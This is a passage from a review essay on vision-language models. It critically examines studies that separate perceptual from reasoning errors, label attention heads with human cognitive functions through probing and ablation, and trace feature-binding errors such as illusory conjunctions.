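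In *Caption This, Reason That*, Weng, Webb and colleagues (2025) had a model write its own captions. They tested perception, attention and memory with pictures of everyday objects in the corners of a frame. Perception tasks asked about an object's category or location. Attention tasks required picking out the relevant object among distractors. In memory tasks, blank or irrelevant pictures followed the relevant one. GPT-4o, the best model tested, scored 91.5% on memory for categories, compared with 96.9% for people. When it had to select an object by location, it scored only 75.9%, compared with 98.8% for people.

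The next table shows how Qwen2.5-VL-7B did with different inputs.

| Task | Images | Own captions | Own captions and images | Correct captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception of category | 83.7% | 85.0% | 77.5% | 81.7% |
| Perception of location | 44.3% | 73.0% | 54.5% | 99.3% |
| Attention, object specified by category | 55.9% | 77.9% | 54.1% | 78.1% |
| Attention, object specified by location | 57.5% | 75.6% | 55.8% | 66.0% |
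| Memory for location | 42.2% | 69.1% | 59.3% | 89.6% |

Giving Qwen its own captions raised its accuracy on location by almost 29 points, even though the captions contain only what it had extracted from the images. Weng and colleagues conclude that the main problem is integrating visual information into the reasoning, rather than seeing or reasoning itself. In *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) also found that models did better on ARC-style puzzles when given their own descriptions of each picture, but they attributed the gain entirely to perception. The two groups disagree partly about what "perception" means. If it includes making visual information available to the language model, the failure Weng and colleagues found is perceptual too.

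Neither account fits all of Qwen's results. Correct captions raised its accuracy on location to 99.3%, so its own captions must often have been wrong or unclear. But when it had to select an object by location, correct captions helped less than its own. Better information can't explain that, although wording might. When Weng and colleagues added the images back alongside the captions, much of the gain disappeared.

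A model may therefore have a correct description and not use it. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) gave models deliberately wrong captions along with the images. In most of the correct answers, the models ignored the caption in their written reasoning, but in other cases they described the scene as the caption did. Asadi and colleagues' missing-image experiment showed that models can also write fluent descriptions of pictures they never received.

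The task names are also questionable. A person doing the memory task has to remember the object after its picture is gone, but a VLM still has that picture's tokens in its input. Most models did about as well on memory as on perception, which would make sense if the memory tasks required little remembering. With correct captions, the attention tasks required no looking, yet Qwen still failed 22% to 34% of them.

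### Reading the kind of error from activations

Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, tested whether a model's activations before it starts to answer can show which kind of error it will make. They showed four open VLMs pictures of celebrities, landmarks, animals and similar subjects, and asked factual questions about them, such as where an insect is native to.

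They counted a moth as recognized if the model said yes to its name and no to three other names. If the model recognized the moth but answered the question wrongly, they asked again with the name in the question. A correct answer meant that the model knew the fact but had not recalled it from the picture, and another wrong answer meant that it did not know the fact. To create failures caused by poor images, they also degraded pictures of recognized moths until the model no longer recognized them.

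Unknown facts were usually the largest group, at 51% to 64% of the questions about plants and animals. The check may inflate this figure, because a model could reject three randomly chosen names with only a rough idea of which moth the image shows. The researchers acknowledge that such a model would pass without recognizing the species precisely enough to answer the question.

They then trained probes to predict the outcome of each check. The scores below are areas under the precision–recall curve, averaged over the four models. A perfect probe scores 100, and the score for guessing depends on how common each outcome is.

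| Distinction | Best probe | Guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Recognized or not | 86.7 | 74.5 |
| Unfamiliar subject or degraded image | 97.0 | 31.4 |
| Correct or wrong answer after recognition | 62.7 | 29.6 |
| Unknown fact or failure to recall it | 53.5 | 49.8 |

The probe may have reached 97.0, apparently the clearest success, just by detecting blur and noise, because every image in one group was degraded and none in the other was. The activations barely separate unknown facts from facts the model failed to recall, a distinction that matters a great deal in human psychology.

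The researchers also used the probes to choose a remedy for each question, such as a repaired image, the subject's name or a relevant fact, all supplied by GPT-5. Accuracy rose by 31 to 39 points. This gain shows that the system is useful, but it doesn't show that each diagnosis was right, because facts from GPT-5 might help with almost any question. Deliberately mismatching remedies and questions would test the diagnoses better. The researchers describe their categories as practical labels, not established causes.

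### A decade of scene descriptions

In *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors*, Murlidaran and Eckstein (2026) traced five kinds of error across nine models from 2017 to 2025. The models described 100 ordinary photographs and 100 film stills of complex social situations. One still shows a boy getting an injection from a laughing nurse. The 2017 model's description was "A young boy wearing a baseball hat and a man", while a 2024 model described the injection and the boy's reaction.

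Twenty people also described each picture, and others chose the best description. The last column shows how similar the models' descriptions with each error were to the chosen one. Descriptions without errors averaged 0.71.

| Error | What the model does | Change by 2025 | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Misses a relevant object | Almost gone | 0.405 |
| Recognition | Misidentifies an object, such as a doorway as a mirror | Almost gone | 0.411 |
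| Hallucination | Mentions something absent, such as a frisbee | Almost gone | 0.381 |
| Scene understanding | Recognizes a relevant object but leaves it out | Almost gone | 0.467 |
| Spatial dependence | Relies on different parts of the picture than people do | Less common on film stills, steady on photographs | 0.560 |

The newer models' descriptions were about as good as the best human ones. They also did well on 100 pictures that had never been online, so memory of the films does not explain the improvement.

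The trends for individual errors are less certain, because the researchers classified the errors of older and newer models differently. For the older models, they checked whether the object detector had marked the missing object. For the newer ones, they asked follow-up questions, such as whether a person beside a wall was holding something. Such a question tells the model where to look, so a model that overlooked the object at first might then find it, and its detection error would be counted as a scene understanding error.

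Spatial dependence is the category most relevant to whether models work as people do, because it concerns how an observer arrives at a description. The researchers covered a third of the picture at a time and measured how much each description changed. They counted an error when the pattern across the three regions correlated too weakly with the human pattern. A correlation over three values is very noisy, so some of these errors may be chance. Their apparently small effect on quality may also be misleading, because the other errors come mostly from older models, whose descriptions were worse in general, while newer models still make spatial dependence errors.

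### How labels depend on the labeller

Many researchers classify a model's errors by reading its written reasoning. Wang and colleagues did this for ARC-style puzzles and attributed about 80% of failures to perception. But they assigned each failure to the earliest step that went wrong, and perceiving the examples was always the first step. When a model misread a picture, they counted the failure as purely perceptual, even if the model would have inferred the wrong rule from a correct reading.

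The choice of rule can change how an error is classified, as one of o3's answers in *VRIQ* shows. In a puzzle with growing stacks of logs, o3 counted 1, 2, 2, 3 and 5 logs, called this the Fibonacci sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, and looked for a stack of eight. It then miscounted the logs in the options and chose the wrong one. If its first counts were right, this is a reasoning error under the earliest-step rule, because o3 stated a pattern that contradicted those counts before it miscounted the options. Someone who looks for the mistake that led directly to the wrong choice could just as reasonably call it a perceptual error.

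Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *MMErroR*, measured how well people can apply such labels in favourable conditions. They had GPT-5 insert one error of perception, knowledge, reasoning or question comprehension into each of 10,000 chains of reasoning. Experts discarded chains that were incoherent, wrongly labelled or open to more than one label, and a further quality check left 1,997. Even on these, human experts matched the official label only 76% to 90% of the time, and the best model 67%. Real errors are probably harder to classify, because nobody has removed the ambiguous ones or ensured that each has a single cause.

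### When seeing depends on reasoning

Some tasks have no clear boundary between seeing and reasoning. In a Bongard problem, a solver sees six pictures that follow a rule and six that don't, and has to state the rule. *Bongards at the Boundary of Perception and Reasoning* (Langenfeld, Beger and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the shapes on one side have a horizontal "neck" and those on the other have a vertical one. Few people would mention the neck if they were describing a single shape. Solvers notice it because they are looking for a difference between the two sides, so what they see depends on their reasoning. A description of each picture written in advance could be correct and still omit the neck, which is the feature needed to find the rule.

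Even when a task can be divided into perception and reasoning, perception may depend on the language model as well as the visual encoder. *Downscaling Intelligence* (2025) found that making the language model smaller weakened basic perception as well as reasoning.

### Repairs that fix one kind of error

If failures of seeing and failures of reasoning are distinct, different kinds of help should repair them. In the frog puzzle, a correct description of the image should help a model that mistook the frog for a lizard but not one that lacked the fact about tadpoles, and supplying that fact should help only the second model. Neuropsychologists call this pattern a double dissociation.

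Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Perception or Reasoning?*, come closest to this test. They took the questions that four VLMs had answered wrongly on 17 benchmarks and tried two ways to correct the errors. The first was meant to improve perception. A stronger model described the picture without seeing the question, and the original model tried again with the description. The second was meant to improve reasoning. The original model described the picture, and the stronger model answered from that description. Perceptual headroom is the share of errors that the first method corrects, and reasoning headroom is the share corrected by the second.

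The results varied by model as well as by test. On MME, two Qwen models had more reasoning headroom than perceptual headroom, while Gemma 3 had much more perceptual headroom. On MathVista, a test of mathematical reasoning, all four models had more perceptual headroom.

But the comparison favours perception. The researchers used descriptions from two stronger models and tested each with and without the picture, so the original model had four chances to correct an error, while the reasoning repair had only two. Independent guesses among four options would hit the right answer at least once 68% of the time in four attempts and 44% in two. The model's attempts are not independent guesses, but the extra chances could account for part of the result on MathVista.

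Either repair can also correct the same error. Suppose a better description corrects 50 of 100 errors and a better reasoner corrects 40. If no error is in both groups, the repairs separate two kinds of failure. If 30 errors are in both, only the description corrects 20 and only the reasoner corrects 10. The headroom figures, 50 and 40, are the same in both cases, so how clearly the two kinds of failure separate depends on the overlap.

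Yang and colleagues' training results more strongly support a real difference between the two kinds of error. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, improved scores less on tests with more perceptual headroom. It improved them more on tests where the stronger reasoner had corrected a larger share of the repairable errors. Gains from training that directly supervised where the model attends in the picture varied more systematically with perceptual headroom. We would expect this pattern if the two kinds of error were distinct, but these are trends across whole tests and do not show that any individual error had a single cause.

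## Attention heads named after human cognitive functions

If a VLM's failures of perception and reasoning are distinct, different parts of the model may be responsible for them. Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Functional Roles of Attention Heads in Vision Language Models*, looked for such parts among the attention heads. They started from the human brain, where the occipital lobe processes visual input, the temporal lobe supports long-term memory, and the parietal and prefrontal cortices contribute to reasoning. They asked whether certain heads play similar roles and reported finding heads for eight functions. Disabling these heads can severely impair a model, but this does not show that they do what their names suggest.

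### How CogVision splits a question

Jiang and colleagues sampled 2,000 questions from nine visual reasoning benchmarks. GPT-4.1 received each question with its correct answer, wrote out reasoning that led to the answer, and split this into subquestions. It tagged each subquestion with the one cognitive function it was supposed to require. One question shows the results of a medical study and asks for the odds ratio, which measures how strongly an exposure is associated with a disease:

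| Subquestion | Answer | Function |
|---|---|---|
| What are the values in the table? | 400 and 100 for the patients, 100 and 400 for the controls | High-level visual reception |
| What is the formula for the odds ratio? | (a × d) / (b × c) | Language knowledge recall |
| What is the odds ratio for these values? | 16 | Mathematical reasoning |
| Which option matches? | B | Decision-making |

The other four functions are low-level visual reception (noticing features such as colour and shape), visual knowledge recall, extracting information from language, and inference, which the researchers define as deriving information that is not directly stated.

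Three annotators judged whether the subquestions followed natural human reasoning, and the researchers dropped a question if any annotator rejected more than 40% of its subquestions. The annotators also corrected wrong labels. About 39% of GPT-4.1's answers to the subquestions conflicted with the output of another model, o3, and one annotator settled each conflict. The resulting dataset, CogVision, has 1,409 questions and 5,744 subquestions.

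But the study has no behavioural or brain data showing that people go through these steps. GPT-4.1 also had the answer before it listed the steps, unlike a person solving the problem.

The researchers also chose the eight functions in advance, and the boundaries between them are unclear. Counting belongs to mathematical reasoning, but number is also listed under low-level visual reception. The paper classes motion as low-level in its main text and high-level in its appendix. The "decision" about the odds ratio only requires finding 16 among the options.

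### What it means for a probe to score above 0.9

Each model answered the subquestions with the earlier subquestions and their answers in its prompt. A language model picked the most important words in each answer, and the researchers averaged each head's output over those words. This gave them one vector, x, per head for each subquestion. They then trained a separate probe for every head and function, which calculates the probability that a subquestion belongs to the function:

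p = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·x))

To compute w·x, the probe multiplies each number in x by a learned weight and adds the results. The inference probe, for example, had to distinguish inference subquestions from an equal number of other subquestions, so guessing would be right half the time.

A head scores above 0.9 if its probe sorts more than 90% of subquestions correctly. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, fewer than 7% of heads scored above 0.9 on at least one of the eight functions. About 2% did so for high-level visual reception, about 2% for mathematical reasoning, and under 1% for each of the other functions. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the model relies on a small set of specialized heads.

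But a probe's accuracy measures how well a head's output identifies the function, and the output can do this even if the head doesn't contribute to the answer. The cut-off is also arbitrary. For their interventions, the researchers used the top-scoring 10% of heads for each function, so for most functions in this model, over nine in ten of the heads named after the function (such as "inference heads" or "recall heads") had scored below 0.9.

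A head's score also depended on the other heads in its layer, because the probe received the average output of all the layer's heads along with the head's own output. In a test on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, including the average greatly changed which heads the researchers chose. Silencing the mathematics heads chosen with the average reduced accuracy to 2.43%, compared with 87.80% for random heads. When the heads were chosen without the average, accuracy was 85.37%, compared with 92.68% for random heads. Including the average may favour whole layers, and silencing much of one layer may do more damage than silencing heads scattered through the model. A comparison with random heads from the same layers would test this.

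### Shortcuts open to a probe

A probe can use any difference between the two groups of subquestions, including differences unrelated to cognitive operations. The head outputs came from the words of the answer, and answers to mathematical subquestions are often numbers, while those to decision-making subquestions often name an option. A "mathematics head" might therefore just respond to numerals. The probe could also use position, since subquestions about seeing tend to come early and decisions tend to come last, after a long prompt.

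To check for differences in wording, Jiang and colleagues compared the lengths and common words of the subquestions for each function. They found broad overlap and concluded that the form did not differ systematically. But a probe can combine many small differences, even when the functions overlap on each one. It would be more convincing to show that a classifier given only the text cannot predict the function. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) controlled for wording differently. It located the units in language models that respond to grammatical agreement and those that respond to swapped nouns or verbs, then measured how much the two sets overlapped.

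The best-known general criticism of probes concerns memorization. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed training a second probe on a control task, in which each word has a fixed random label. "Cup" might belong to category 7 wherever it appears. Only a probe that memorizes the labels can do well, so they subtract its score:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

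In *Refit the Probe* (2026), probes identified with at least 99.97% accuracy whether a sequence contained an odd or even number of ones. The control probes stayed within 0.2 percentage points of the 50% expected from guessing.

Other researchers dispute how well control tasks work. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one method scored 74.48% on a control task. By that measure it would be the least selective probe in the study, but a different test had indicated the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that activations contain nothing that helps with random labels. For instance, if activations identify the word "cup", they also help a probe learn the random label assigned to "cup". *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with a measure of how compactly the labels can be encoded using the activations.

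Memorization is probably not the main problem with CogVision, because Jiang and colleagues tested their probes on new questions and used linear probes, which Hewitt and Liang found to be more selective on one of their tasks. A more relevant control comes from *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026). Its probes had to predict whether an intervention using a particular internal state would succeed, and they could have done this partly by detecting how far along the reasoning the state was. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position. All 50 real probes beat the probes trained on shuffled labels, so they detected more than position. CogVision needs the same comparison, with the type of answer held constant as well.

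### Silencing and swapping heads

Jiang and colleagues also silenced the top 10% of heads for a function by multiplying their outputs by 0.001, and compared the result with silencing an equal number of random heads. On inference subquestions, Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 85.32% with random heads silenced and 1.27% with the top heads silenced.

This is one of the largest effects, and other models were affected much less. The next table shows the effect of silencing the heads for high-level visual reception, first on CogVision and then on OK-VQA, a test of general knowledge about pictures. The last two columns show the effect of silencing the mathematics heads on Clevr-Math, a test of arithmetic about objects in a scene.

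| Model | CogVision, random heads silenced | CogVision, chosen heads silenced | OK-VQA before | OK-VQA after | Clevr-Math before | Clevr-Math after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 86.06% | 16.67% | 54% | 7% | 94% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 89.51% | 73.83% | 55% | 55% | 70% | 59% |
| InternVL3-2B | 88.75% | 76.61% | 46% | 44% | 20% | 29% |
| InternVL3-8B | 91.25% | 65.97% | 51% | 53% | 93% | 13% |
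| Gemma 3n E2B | 67.64% | 63.48% | 21% | 18% | 14% | 14% |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 38.65% | 21.24% | 20% | 21% | 14% | 13% |

The paper reports a significant drop across all models on the two outside benchmarks, but its table contradicts this. On OK-VQA, only Qwen2.5-VL-3B lost more than three points, and two models improved slightly. On Clevr-Math, two models' scores fell sharply, but InternVL3-2B gained nine points. The Gemma models scored too low from the start to show much of a loss. The paper also doesn't compare the chosen heads with random ones on either benchmark. On CogVision, it reports that they differed significantly from random heads in nearly all cases, but 11 of the 48 p-values are above 0.05.

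When a model does collapse, the cause may be general damage. After the researchers silenced the heads for understanding language, one model answered a question with "Your answer here", apparently a placeholder copied from its instructions. In a more specific failure, a model had to add six purple cylinders to the three in a picture. With its mathematics heads silenced, it listed three cylinders, stated that there were two, and answered eight. It added correctly but started from a wrong count, so the error could just as well be visual.

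General damage cannot easily explain another of the study's results. When the researchers silenced the heads for one function and tested a different one, accuracy fell less than when the heads and the test matched. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Mirrors*, an earlier study of text-only models by an overlapping team, give figures for two functions, retrieving information from the text and recalling stored knowledge:

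| Model | Heads silenced | Retrieval accuracy | Recall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Random | 75.29% | 53.54% |
| Qwen3-8B | Retrieval | 38.24% | 57.58% |
| Qwen3-8B | Recall | 71.18% | 30.30% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Random | 84.71% | 83.84% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Retrieval | 8.24% | 33.33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Recall | 75.29% | 38.38% |

In Qwen3-8B, silencing either set of heads mainly affected that set's own function, which is a double dissociation. The labels fit less cleanly in Llama, where silencing the retrieval heads harmed recall even more than silencing the recall heads did.

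Jiang and colleagues also swapped the chosen heads' activations in Qwen2.5-VL-3B for activations from a subquestion about another function. This is a useful check because swapped heads carry values that the model normally produces, while silenced heads carry almost nothing. Swapping lowered accuracy on inference subquestions to 14.32%. On language knowledge recall, accuracy was 12.86% after swapping and 57.14% after silencing, perhaps because wrong information does more harm than missing information. But the results don't include swaps in random heads, which might also have lowered accuracy.

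### When early steps fail

In another experiment on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the researchers silenced the heads for an early function and let the model pass its own answers on to later subquestions. They used only subquestions the model had originally answered correctly, so every score would be 100% without the silencing.

| Heads silenced | Mathematical reasoning | Decision-making | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
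| Visual knowledge recall | 50.00% | 54.55% | 54.17% |
| Language knowledge recall | 16.67% | 56.25% | 65.22% |
| Extracting information from language | 22.22% | 57.89% | 51.61% |
| Low-level visual reception | 27.27% | 72.73% | 59.09% |
| High-level visual reception | 33.96% | 64.29% | 53.95% |

Jiang and colleagues infer that the model has a hierarchy in which early functions support later ones. They say that silencing the recall heads particularly harmed decision-making, although mathematical reasoning fell further in both cases.

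The dependence comes at least partly from the dataset. GPT-4.1 was told to make each subquestion build on the previous ones, so a wrong value from the medical table leads to a wrong odds ratio no matter which heads caused the error. To test whether the named heads have any further effect on later steps, researchers could silence random heads until the early answers are as bad as they are without the named heads, then compare the later answers.

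### Boosting the same heads

If the heads carry out the functions in their names, strengthening them might improve performance. The researchers averaged each head's activations over correct answers, subtracted the average over incorrect ones, and shifted the head's output slightly in that direction. About two thirds of the CogVision scores rose and the rest stayed the same or fell. Only a few rose by more than four points. On the three outside benchmarks, no model gained more than three points.

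One of the paper's main examples is InternVL3-8B, whose accuracy on visual knowledge recall rose from 88.54% to 91.67%. That part of the test has 96 subquestions, so the gain is three more correct answers. Even a large gain would be weak evidence for the label, because the direction is defined by the difference between right and wrong answers. It could represent confidence or a cleaner image as easily as recall.

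### The same method with other lists of functions

In March 2026, members of the same team applied the method to spatial reasoning in *Attention in Space* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026). They built CogVSR, a dataset of 1,142 questions and 3,759 subquestions. They again used eight functions, but dropped inference and added spatial perception and relational reasoning. *Cognitive Mirrors* used a different eight, including understanding grammar. All three studies found small sets of heads for every function on their lists. Since the method succeeded with each list, its success gives no reason to prefer one list over the others as a description of the model.

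Silencing the heads for spatial perception lowered accuracy on all four outside benchmarks in all three models tested. On VSR, which asks whether a sentence about a picture is true or false, scores fell from 62–66% to 18–24%. A model that had lost only spatial perception could still guess and would score about 50%. These models must often have given no usable answer or been systematically wrong, so the result does not isolate spatial perception. The comparison with random heads on CogVSR is also hard to judge, because for several models the spatial perception scores with random heads silenced are identical to those the paper lists elsewhere for the untouched models.

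Boosting the spatial heads raised accuracy on the outside benchmarks by at most 1.25 points. Marking the objects in the picture with boxes and masks worked much better. It raised InternVL3-2B's accuracy on spatial perception from 56.82% to 68.64%. With the objects marked, more heads in two other models passed the threshold for a spatial label, which the paper describes as activating latent spatial heads. But the boxes also show the model where the objects are, which could explain the accuracy gain on its own.

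### From brain regions to heads

Neuroscientists have long debated a similar step from location to function. In *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, Poldrack (2006) examined "reverse inference", in which researchers infer from activity in a brain region that a particular mental process is taking place. For example, a writer in the *New York Times* claimed in 2011 that activity in the insula, a region deep in the brain, showed that people literally love their iPhones. Poldrack and 44 other neuroscientists replied that the insula takes part in several psychological processes, so activity there cannot show which one is occurring.

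Bayes' theorem shows what such an inference is worth:

P(process | activity) = P(activity | process) × P(process) / P(activity)

Suppose people feel love in 20% of the situations studied, and the insula is active in 90% of those and 50% of the others. Activity then raises the probability of love from 20% to only 31%. If the insula were active in just 5% of the other situations, the probability would be 82%. The strength of the inference therefore depends largely on how selective the region is.

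The same problem arises when a researcher sees that an "inference head" is active on a new question and concludes that the model is inferring. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 18% of the functional heads served more than one of the eight functions. The figure would be about 33% if each function had been assigned a random 10% of the model's heads, so the heads are somewhat selective among the eight functions. Nobody knows how they respond to other tasks, such as translating a sign or describing a mood.

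A difference can also be statistically significant but too small to identify a process. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) measured selectivity in a multimodal model using tasks that neuroscientists use to locate brain networks. Selectivity, measured as a difference relative to the spread of responses, was 1.39 for language and only 0.15 for reasoning about other people's beliefs, although both were highly significant.

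Poldrack argued that reverse inference is not deductively valid but still provides some information. In a companion paper, Henson (2006) proposed "forward inference", which uses different patterns of brain activity to decide between rival theories of a task. For VLMs, this would mean starting with two accounts of how a model answers a question and finding a case where the accounts predict different activity in the heads.

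Researchers can also silence parts of a model to check whether a part that responds to a task is needed for it, which they cannot do at will in a healthy brain. Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) ran this test on 11 text-only models and five VLMs in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*. They selected units that responded more to stories about false beliefs than to stories about outdated photographs, and others that responded more to hard sums than to easy ones.

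Silencing the top 1% of units did not lower accuracy significantly more than silencing random units or the least active ones. On one mathematics test, silencing the least active units was the most harmful. Silencing units selected with sums affected reasoning about beliefs more than silencing units selected with stories about beliefs. These results do not directly contradict Jiang and colleagues, because they concern individual units rather than attention heads, but they show that selecting units with a task from brain research does not guarantee that the units are labeled correctly.

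The method has worked better for reading. In *Inducing Dyslexia in Vision Language Models*, Honarmand, Sharma and colleagues (2025) used stimuli from neuroscience to find units that respond to written words. When they disrupted these units, the model had trouble reading but could still understand images and language in general, according to EPFL, their university. Unlike CogVision, this study tied the label to a particular brain region and a known human disorder.

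Jiang and colleagues claim less than their labels suggest. They write that they "do not claim complete alignment" between VLMs and the human brain, and they do not equate their analysis of heads with human reasoning as a whole. They also acknowledge that their eight predefined functions may leave out others, and that they did not examine the layers' other components. Even a claim of partial alignment would need human data to support it.

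### Names that describe an operation

Other researchers give heads narrower names that are easier to check. *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* identifies "visual retrieval heads", about 1.7% to 2.6% of all heads, which link a description in the text to the matching region of the image. Gandikota and Bau, in *Gaze Heads*, describe heads that follow the part of the image the model is writing about, much as people look at each object when they mention it. "Gaze" is a human term, but here it means where the head attends at each word, which researchers can measure.

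Che and colleagues likewise distinguish between heads whose output can be decoded as the correct count and heads that attend mainly to the image and do not encode a number. One can test either label by checking whether the head does the same thing when the model is given a new image. The label "inference" is much harder to disprove because it does not specify what a head should attend to or output.

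### An experiment on "inference" heads

To test the label, researchers could start with pairs of pictures that share a question and an answer. For the question "Is there a red cup behind the jug?", one picture could show the cup through a glass jug. In the other, the jug could be opaque, with a red handle sticking out from behind it, so the observer has to infer the cup. Keeping the wording, the answer and the position in the prompt the same removes the shortcuts available in CogVision. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) describes this practice in brain research, where researchers contrast a task with a closely matched control that does not need the ability being studied.

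The heads would come from CogVision, and the researchers would weaken them in stages to avoid breaking the model. They would do the same to random heads from the same layers. They would also include a new kind of inference, such as working out from text alone who must have eaten the last biscuit. Three explanations of the original result lead to different predictions:

| Test | The heads serve inference | The heads respond to the form of a question or answer | Weakening them causes general damage |
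|---|---|---|---|
| Cup hidden behind the jug | Accuracy falls | Same change as for the visible cup | Accuracy falls |
| Cup visible through the jug | Little change | Same change as for the hidden cup | Accuracy falls |
| New kind of inference, in text | Accuracy falls | Little change if the form is different | Accuracy falls |

Even if the first column were correct, the heads might support inference in a way unrelated to human inference. The researchers would therefore need people's errors on the same questions, preferably from people under some strain, such as remembering a string of letters while answering. The human name would have real support if weakening these heads made the model fail on the same questions as these people and choose the same wrong answers, and weakening other heads did not.

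Research on aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage, shows why the comparison with other heads is essential. Yang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns*, added noise to the language model inside the VLM LLaVA 1.6 and compared its naming errors with those of 278 patients. They sorted responses into seven categories, such as naming a related object, inventing a word or giving no answer. For 97.8% of patients, at least one damaged version of the model matched in six or more categories.

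They could choose from 4,000 combinations of layer, amount of noise and share of units, each run 50 times. With only five randomly selected combinations, the figure was about 35%, compared with 26% for artificial profiles whose categories varied independently. The damaged model also rarely replaced a word with one that sounds similar, a common human error. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) likewise found that damaged text-only models resembled some types of aphasia more than others, but had very different combinations of symptoms from patients.

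Yang and colleagues also added noise only to the units that responded most during picture naming, which changed the share of patients matched by about one percentage point. Human-like errors therefore did not depend on damaging the units that looked most relevant to language. To test whether the inference heads matter in particular, researchers would have to set the amount of weakening before looking at the human answers and give the other heads an equal chance to match them.

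## Mixed-up colours and shapes: errors traced to their cause inside the model

Researchers have got further in tracing the cause of another kind of error, in which an observer registers the right colours and shapes but combines them wrongly. Psychologists have a theory of why people make this error and what prevents it, and several studies have tested the theory using VLMs' internal activations.

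### Why features get mixed up

People who glimpse a green square and a red circle sometimes report a red square. Psychologists call this error an illusory conjunction, and it happens when people must answer quickly or are distracted. The binding problem is the question of how a visual system avoids such errors.

The problem comes from reusing the same codes for different objects. A system could have a separate code for every combination, but with eight colours and eight shapes it would need 64 codes, and nothing it learned about red squares would carry over to red triangles. With shared codes for colours and shapes, it needs only 16, and what it learns about red applies to everything red. But if it adds up the codes for everything in view, it gets the same total for two different scenes:

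(green + square) + (red + circle) = (red + square) + (green + circle)

The total shows which features are present but not which belong together. Attending to one object at a time removes the ambiguity, because only that object's features are then active. This is the serial step in Treisman and Gelade's theory of visual search.

A VLM's image tokens keep different places in the picture separate, so the model does not simply add up the whole picture. In *Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models*, Michalkiewicz, Baktashmotlagh and Balakrishnan (2026) measured how much this matters. They trained classifiers on the output of the encoder SigLIP to name the colour and shape of a small target among 10 to 50 distractors. An answer counted only if the classifier was also right after the target had swapped features with another object. Classifiers given a single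 summary vector for the whole picture succeeded at most 3.5% of the time, compared with 2.8% for guessing. A classifier that learned to select the relevant tokens before answering reached 93.5%.

Averaging the tokens explains much of the difference. If a change to the target affects only 4 of 784 tokens, the overall average moves about 0.5% as much as those four do. SigLIP's tokens therefore contained the combination of colour and shape, at least in these simple pictures, but a system could still lose it by averaging them. Photographs were harder, and even a classifier given the target's location answered both questions in a pair correctly only 33% of the time.

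### Errors that rise with shared features

In *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024) proposed that the binding problem explains why VLMs failed at simple tasks with several objects. They tested GPT-4V, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.5.

In the search task, the models looked for a target among 4 to 50 distractors. When colour alone set the target apart, every model was always right. When the target was a green L among red Ls and green Ts, accuracy was about 90% with five objects and fell substantially as objects were added. In the counting task, accuracy was very high for up to about five objects and dropped sharply with six or more. The models counted best when every object had its own colour and shape, and worst when all the objects were identical.

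The scene description task tested the theory more directly. Models listed the colour and shape of every object in scenes of 8 to 15 objects. They made more errors in scenes with more "feature triplets", sets of three objects in which one pair shares one feature and another pair shares a different one. For example, a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle form a triplet, and mixing up their features could produce a yellow X.

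Campbell and colleagues also split a puzzle about pairs of objects into separate images, which should reduce interference. GPT-4V then listed all the features correctly every time, up from 85% of the time, and GPT-4o's accuracy on relations between objects rose from 88% to 98%. The paper reports that every model improved unless it was already near the maximum, but Gemini's accuracy on the full puzzle rose only from 56% to 60%, which could be chance.

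The researchers compare these results to those of people forced to answer quickly. But they collected no data on human search, as Zhang and colleagues point out, and the models were not forced to hurry. The search and counting prompts included an instruction to describe each object before answering, which is a serial procedure, at least in words. Listing the objects in text evidently did not prevent the errors.

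The scoring also doesn't show what caused the errors. In scene description, the researchers counted the changes needed to turn a model's list into the correct one, so leaving out an object counted as an error, just as listing a yellow X did. Scenes with many triplets have fewer distinct colours and shapes, which may also make it easier for a model to lose its place in the list.

### Newer models and real photographs

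Leading models no longer fail these search displays. In *Do vision-language models search like humans?*, Wick found that GPT-4o was right 50% of the time with 32 letters, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 were right 98% of the time. Jia and colleagues found that counting has improved too, though unevenly.

Wick's results also cast doubt on how many of the older search errors were illusory conjunctions. A model that combined the red of one letter with the shape of a T would report a red T that wasn't there. The weaker models almost never reported an absent target, and nearly all their errors were missed targets. Zhang and colleagues' small models did report many absent targets, but only in some conditions.

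In *InstaBind-Lite*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) traced wrong answers about real photographs to their source. They collected 524 images with groups of three to six objects of the same kind, such as cars in a row, and asked 9,580 questions about the objects' colours and positions. Gemini 3.5 Flash gave an answer that belonged to another object in the group 5.79% of the time, compared with 9.31% for Qwen3-VL-Plus and an average of 19.84% for five older open models.

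About 80% of these answers came from an object next to the right one, which Xu and colleagues take as evidence that neighbours compete. But most of the groups had only three objects, and in a row of three, a randomly chosen wrong object is next to the right one two thirds of the time. Across all the groups, a random wrong choice would be a neighbour about 60% of the time. The design of some questions also raises the figure. If a model is asked for the colour of the car to the right of the red car and answers "red", that answer must come from a neighbour.

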